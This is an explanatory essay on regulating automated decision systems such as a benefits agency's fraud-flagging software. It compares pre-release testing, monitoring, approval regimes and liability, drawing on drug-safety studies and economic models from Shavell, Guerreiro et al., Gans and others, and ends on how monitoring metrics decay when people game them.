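Delaying a system's release is harmful overall only if the system does more good than harm. A 13-week shadow run at the agency would postpone the detection of 312 fraudulent claims, if nothing else screened them, but it would also postpone 988 wrongful flags. Whether that delay does more harm than good depends on how one weighs late detection against wrongful flags. If a warning system really saved patients, some would die because its release was delayed. Delaying Robodebt, however, would have spared a great many people false debts.

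Monitoring depends more than testing on the builders' openness. If they hide a bad test result, an auditor who obtains the system can rerun the test, but an auditor who reads a risk register will not find the risks the builders left out. But appeals and complaints come from claimants, so once the agency counts them, the builders have less control over this evidence than over their own tests.

### Drugs and medical devices

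New drugs go through far more demanding tests than most software, usually including randomised trials, and regulators still discover many problems afterwards. In 2017, Nicholas Downing and colleagues reported in the medical journal *JAMA* on 222 drugs that the FDA approved between 2001 and 2010. After approval, 71 of them (32%) had at least one new safety event, meaning a withdrawal, a boxed warning (the FDA's strongest kind) or a public safety notice. Only three of the 123 events were withdrawals. The median time from approval to a drug's first event was 4.2 years.

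A trial of a few thousand people cannot rule out a harm that affects one patient in 10,000, so these figures don't mean that testing failed for a third of the drugs. Doctors could keep prescribing most of these drugs, with better information about the risks. The study also excludes drugs that never reached patients because trials showed them to be dangerous or useless. Safety events were more common among drugs that the FDA approved through an accelerated process or close to its deadline. Hurried reviews may miss more problems, though these drugs may also have differed from the rest in other ways.

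AI medical devices generally face a lighter review. Most reach the US market because they resemble an existing device, often without a clinical trial. In a 2025 study in *JAMA Health Forum*, Tinglong Dai of Johns Hopkins University and colleagues examined 950 of these devices and found 182 recalls involving 60 of them. About 43% of the recalls came within a year of authorisation. The most common cause was a diagnostic or measurement error, and most of the recalled devices had reached the market without reported clinical validation. A fault found within months is more likely to be one that a better test would have caught, so this study supports stricter testing more than the drug study does.

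Both comparisons have limits. A recall can be a simple software correction, and a device with no recall may have a fault that nobody has noticed. A pill has the same chemistry ten years after approval, whereas the agency's system may behave differently as soon as the tax office changes a form. Decision systems therefore probably need monitoring even more than drugs do. Yet doctors and manufacturers have long had channels for reporting side effects, and few benefits offices have anything similar for wrongful suspensions.

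### Prior regulation and later liability

Economists have long studied a related choice, between regulating a dangerous activity in advance and making people pay for the harm they cause. In 1977, the economist Donald Wittman described this as a choice between monitoring inputs and monitoring outputs. A speed limit regulates an input, how fast someone drives, while liability for a crash applies to the output. The better choice depends partly on which is cheaper to observe. At the agency, an inspector can easily see whether a test took place, but someone has to investigate each suspension to learn whether it was wrongful.

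Shavell (1984), in *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety*, identified four factors that matter when choosing between liability and regulation: whether the authorities or the private parties know more about the risk, whether those responsible could pay for the harm, whether anyone would sue them, and what each approach costs to administer. The builders of a decision system usually know more about it than a regulator does, which favours liability, but victims may not sue because they may not know that software caused their loss, and this is a reason to regulate.

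Shavell (1983), in *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation*, puts some of this into mathematical form. A company spends x on care, such as testing. The probability of an accident, p(x), falls as x rises, and an accident does harm h. The ideal amount of care minimises x + p(x)h. A regulator who cannot tell companies apart has to set one standard for the average risk, which is too strict for the safer companies and too lax for the more dangerous ones. Under liability each company adjusts its care to its own risk, but considers only what it expects to pay. If q is the probability that victims sue and y is everything the company owns, it minimises

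x + p(x) × q × min(h, y)

and takes too little care whenever q is below 1 or y is below h.

In this example, half of all providers sell systems that could do £10 million of harm, and the other half sell systems that could do £90 million. Each extra £1 million spent on care cuts the probability of an accident by 63% (p(x) = e⁻ˣ, with x in millions), and every provider could afford to pay for the harm. The table shows the average cost per provider, including care and expected harm.

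| | Victims sue half the time | Victims sue one time in ten |
|---|---|---|
| Liability alone | £4.7 million | £11.1 million |
| Regulation alone | £4.9 million | £4.9 million |
| Both | £4.6 million | £4.9 million |
| Ideal care by every provider | £4.4 million | £4.4 million |

When victims sue half the time, combining regulation and liability is best. The regulator can lower the required spending from £3.9 million to £2.3 million, the ideal amount for the safer providers, because the threat of lawsuits makes the more dangerous ones spend £3.8 million anyway. When victims rarely sue, liability adds nothing and the required spending has to go back up. Shavell proves more generally that some combination of the two is best unless liability is so weak that it makes no difference or so complete that regulation is unnecessary. In an extension of the model, regulation can also correct for companies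 that underestimate the risk.

Benefit claimants are probably closer to the right-hand column. People who have just lost their income can seldom afford a lawyer, although some did sue over Michigan's fraud findings. American courts also often dismiss claims for purely economic loss, according to *Negligence Liability for AI Developers* (Choi, 2024), and a missed payment is such a loss.

Monitoring can make liability stronger. Records of who was wrongly suspended, and why, help victims prove their case, which raises q and gives providers more reason to test. For the same reason, an agency that fears lawsuits may prefer not to keep such records, so a law that relies on liability needs to require agencies to keep them.

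### A limited trial, then a decision

Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2026), in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, study algorithms whose harm to society nobody knows in advance. Their model has two periods and one developer, who expects less harm than everyone else does. In the first period the developer can release the algorithm to everyone or to a limited number of people. A limited release may reveal how harmful the algorithm is, and the developer can still withdraw it in the second period.

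Making the developer pay for all the harm afterwards would be enough if everyone held the same beliefs about the risk. But an optimistic developer expects to pay little and so releases too much. A tax in advance could correct this only if the regulator knew what each developer believed, and developers would pretend to be pessimists because the model's ideal tax is lower for pessimists. Liability deters even less when the harm exceeds what the developer can pay.

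The best policy in the model has two stages. If the expected benefit of each person's use exceeds the expected harm it does to everyone, the regulator allows full release. Otherwise it limits the number of users, looks at the results, and then approves the algorithm or has it withdrawn. The right number of users depends on how much the regulator can learn from them. Suppose 10,000 users would be certain to give an answer, and a smaller trial of m users gives one with probability (m/10,000)^α, where α is less than 1. In a population of N, the best trial has this many users, up to a maximum of 10,000:

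10,000 × (αΛN / 10,000)^(1/(1 − α))

Λ is the expected future gain from learning the answer, divided by the net harm of letting one more person use the algorithm now. With α = ½, N = 100,000 and Λ = 0.05, the regulator would allow 625 users and have a 25% chance of learning the answer. A developer who ignored most of the harm to others might set Λ at 0.1 and allow 2,500 users.

Guerreiro and colleagues call this limited release beta testing, but it is a pilot, because a harmful algorithm would harm real people. Their result supports a small release with careful monitoring and a regulator who can end it, rather than more tests on past data. If nobody can reverse the release, the regulator learns about any harm too late to help. It should then forbid any algorithm whose expected harm exceeds its benefit.

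The result also depends on evaluating every outcome in the model by the regulator's beliefs. A regulator who is too fearful would keep useful systems off the market, and this would count as ideal. In an earlier version, published in 2023, Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles concluded that neither approval nor compulsory testing was sufficient, and that testing combined with liability came close to the best outcome if tests were cheap. In the 2026 version, they acknowledge that liability works well when developers know much more than regulators, the two largely agree about the risks, and victims can prove their losses.

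### Learning about harm through use

*Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2023) concludes that society should adopt a risky technology gradually while it learns about the dangers. *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption* (Gans, 2024) replies that this depends on how people learn. If a laboratory can discover the harm over time, nobody needs to use the technology to learn about it, but if the harm appears only in use, people learn nothing by waiting.

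In Gans's model, full use brings a benefit b in each of two periods and, if the technology is harmful, damage d, which is larger than b. The probability that it is harmful is μ. Full use in the first period reveals the truth, and society stops if the news is bad. With δ as the weight given to the second period, the value of full use is

b − μd + δ(1 − μ)b

If b = 1, d = 4 and δ = 0.9, someone who could learn nothing from using the technology would adopt it only if the probability of harm was below 25%. Because people do learn from using it, adoption is worthwhile up to a probability of about 39%. (The threshold printed in the 2024 manuscript has a minus sign where this expression gives a plus.) If adoption is irreversible, the chance to learn should make an optimist more cautious, while a pessimist may still want to start on a small scale.

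The argument assumes that harm becomes visible once enough people use the technology, but detecting it often requires monitoring. If full use reveals a harmful system only half the time, the threshold in the example drops from 39% to 30%. With no monitoring at all, it returns to 25%. An organisation that wants to release a system early to learn from it should therefore first show that it would notice the harm.

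Gans also points out that reducing the damage makes early learning less valuable. If the agency keeps paying people until an investigator has decided their case, a wrongful flag harms them much less, and it matters less whether the alarm comes in week 3 or week 14. The model adds up benefits and damage regardless of who receives them. At the agency, taxpayers gain when the system catches fraud, but honest claimants bear the harm from the mistakes the agency learns from.

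### Approval, lawsuits or both

Some people want regulators to approve dangerous systems before anyone can use them. In *An FDA for Algorithms* (2017), the lawyer Andrew Tutt proposed a US agency that would classify algorithms by their potential for harm and keep some off the market until trials had proved them safe and effective. He doubted that the courts could handle algorithms that even experts find hard to explain or predict. *Community Driven Approaches to Research in Technology & Society* (Venkatasubramanian, Gebru and colleagues, 2024) presents a similar view from the perspective of those affected, and proposes placing the burden of proof on a system's creator. The report came out of a workshop with 53 people, about half of them from affected communities or advocates for them.

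The best reason to demand proof of safety before release is fairness. A provider has the data, the staff and the choice of when to release, while a claimant without income has none of these. But to show that an error affects fewer than one claim in 100,000, a provider would need 300,000 test claims in which it never occurs, so an approval agency would have to accept weaker evidence or refuse nearly every system. Its approval would also be little evidence that a system is safe after retraining. Venkatasubramanian and colleagues recognise that nobody can demonstrate safety in every context, and they also want a way to ban harmful systems.

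Choi prefers negligence law, under which courts would decide whether the people who designed, tested and maintained a system took enough care. Courts can apply it without waiting for a new statute, and can expect more care from the makers of a self-driving car than from developers in a less dangerous field. But there is little agreement on what careful AI development involves. A claimant would also have to show that proper care by the developer would have prevented the injury, which is hard when an investigator has wrongly confirmed the system's flag. Negligence law also compensates people only after an injury, and the delay matters to someone who cannot borrow money for the rent during a long lawsuit. *In Praise of Ex Ante Regulation* notes that timing would not matter in a world with perfect information, fully rational people, and complete credit or insurance markets.

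A combined system would use rules before release and lawsuits afterwards. Pasquale argues in *Data-Informed Duties in AI Development* that regulators' standards could help judges decide what counts as reasonable care. Developers would have to ensure that training data reflected the people a system affects, and later detect and correct problems before they did great harm. He draws on *Thompson v. Nason Hospital*, a Pennsylvania case in which the court held that a hospital has its own duty to keep patients safe and cannot leave all responsibility to its doctors. By analogy, the benefits agency could not escape responsibility by blaming the company that built its software.

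People who favour a combination disagree about whether passing a test should protect a company from lawsuits. Schwartzstein and Shleifer (2013), in *An Activity-Generating Theory of Regulation*, argue that uncertainty caused by courts' mistakes discourages useful activity, and that compliance with a safety standard should sometimes rule out liability. This would be risky for decision systems, because a certified provider would have less reason to look for harm after release. Legislators could instead make the protection depend on continued monitoring, so that a provider who ignored an alarm would lose it.

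### When monitoring becomes predictable

Monitoring can also lose its value once people know what it measures. Gasser and colleagues praise the EU's AI Act for requiring checks after release, but warn that these checks may become predictable or less closely tied to the harm they are supposed to track. They compare this with the Hubble Space Telescope, whose mirror was misshapen by about two microns. Engineers had tested it before launch, but their instruments were badly calibrated, and no effective independent check revealed the mistake.

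At the benefits agency, staff who are judged on the number of successful appeals might start steering unhappy claimants towards an informal complaint. Suppose everyone with a wrongful flag used to win an appeal, and the steering reduces that to one in ten. The alarm then comes in week 30 instead of week 14. If the response takes one week, about 77 more people lose their payments, while the appeal figures make the system look as if it is improving.

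Gasser and colleagues recommend regular independent reviews of whether each measure still tracks what it should, several evaluators with different incentives, and expiry dates for measures that nobody has revalidated. The agency could ask outside investigators to re-examine a random sample of suspended claims every year. If successful appeals fell but the sample contained as many honest claimants as before, the agency would know it could no longer trust the appeal count.

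Much of the evidence from Gasser and colleagues concerns language models and public benchmarks, where test questions have leaked into the training data. A simple fraud model does not learn to avoid an appeal count unless someone trains it to, so at the agency most of the pressure on that count would come from managers and staff. Gasser and colleagues consider it inevitable that any measure will decay, but they do not estimate how fast. If the agency replaced its measures too often, it could no longer compare one year with the next. It could keep the old appeal count for a year or two alongside any new signal, and investigate if the two began to diverge.
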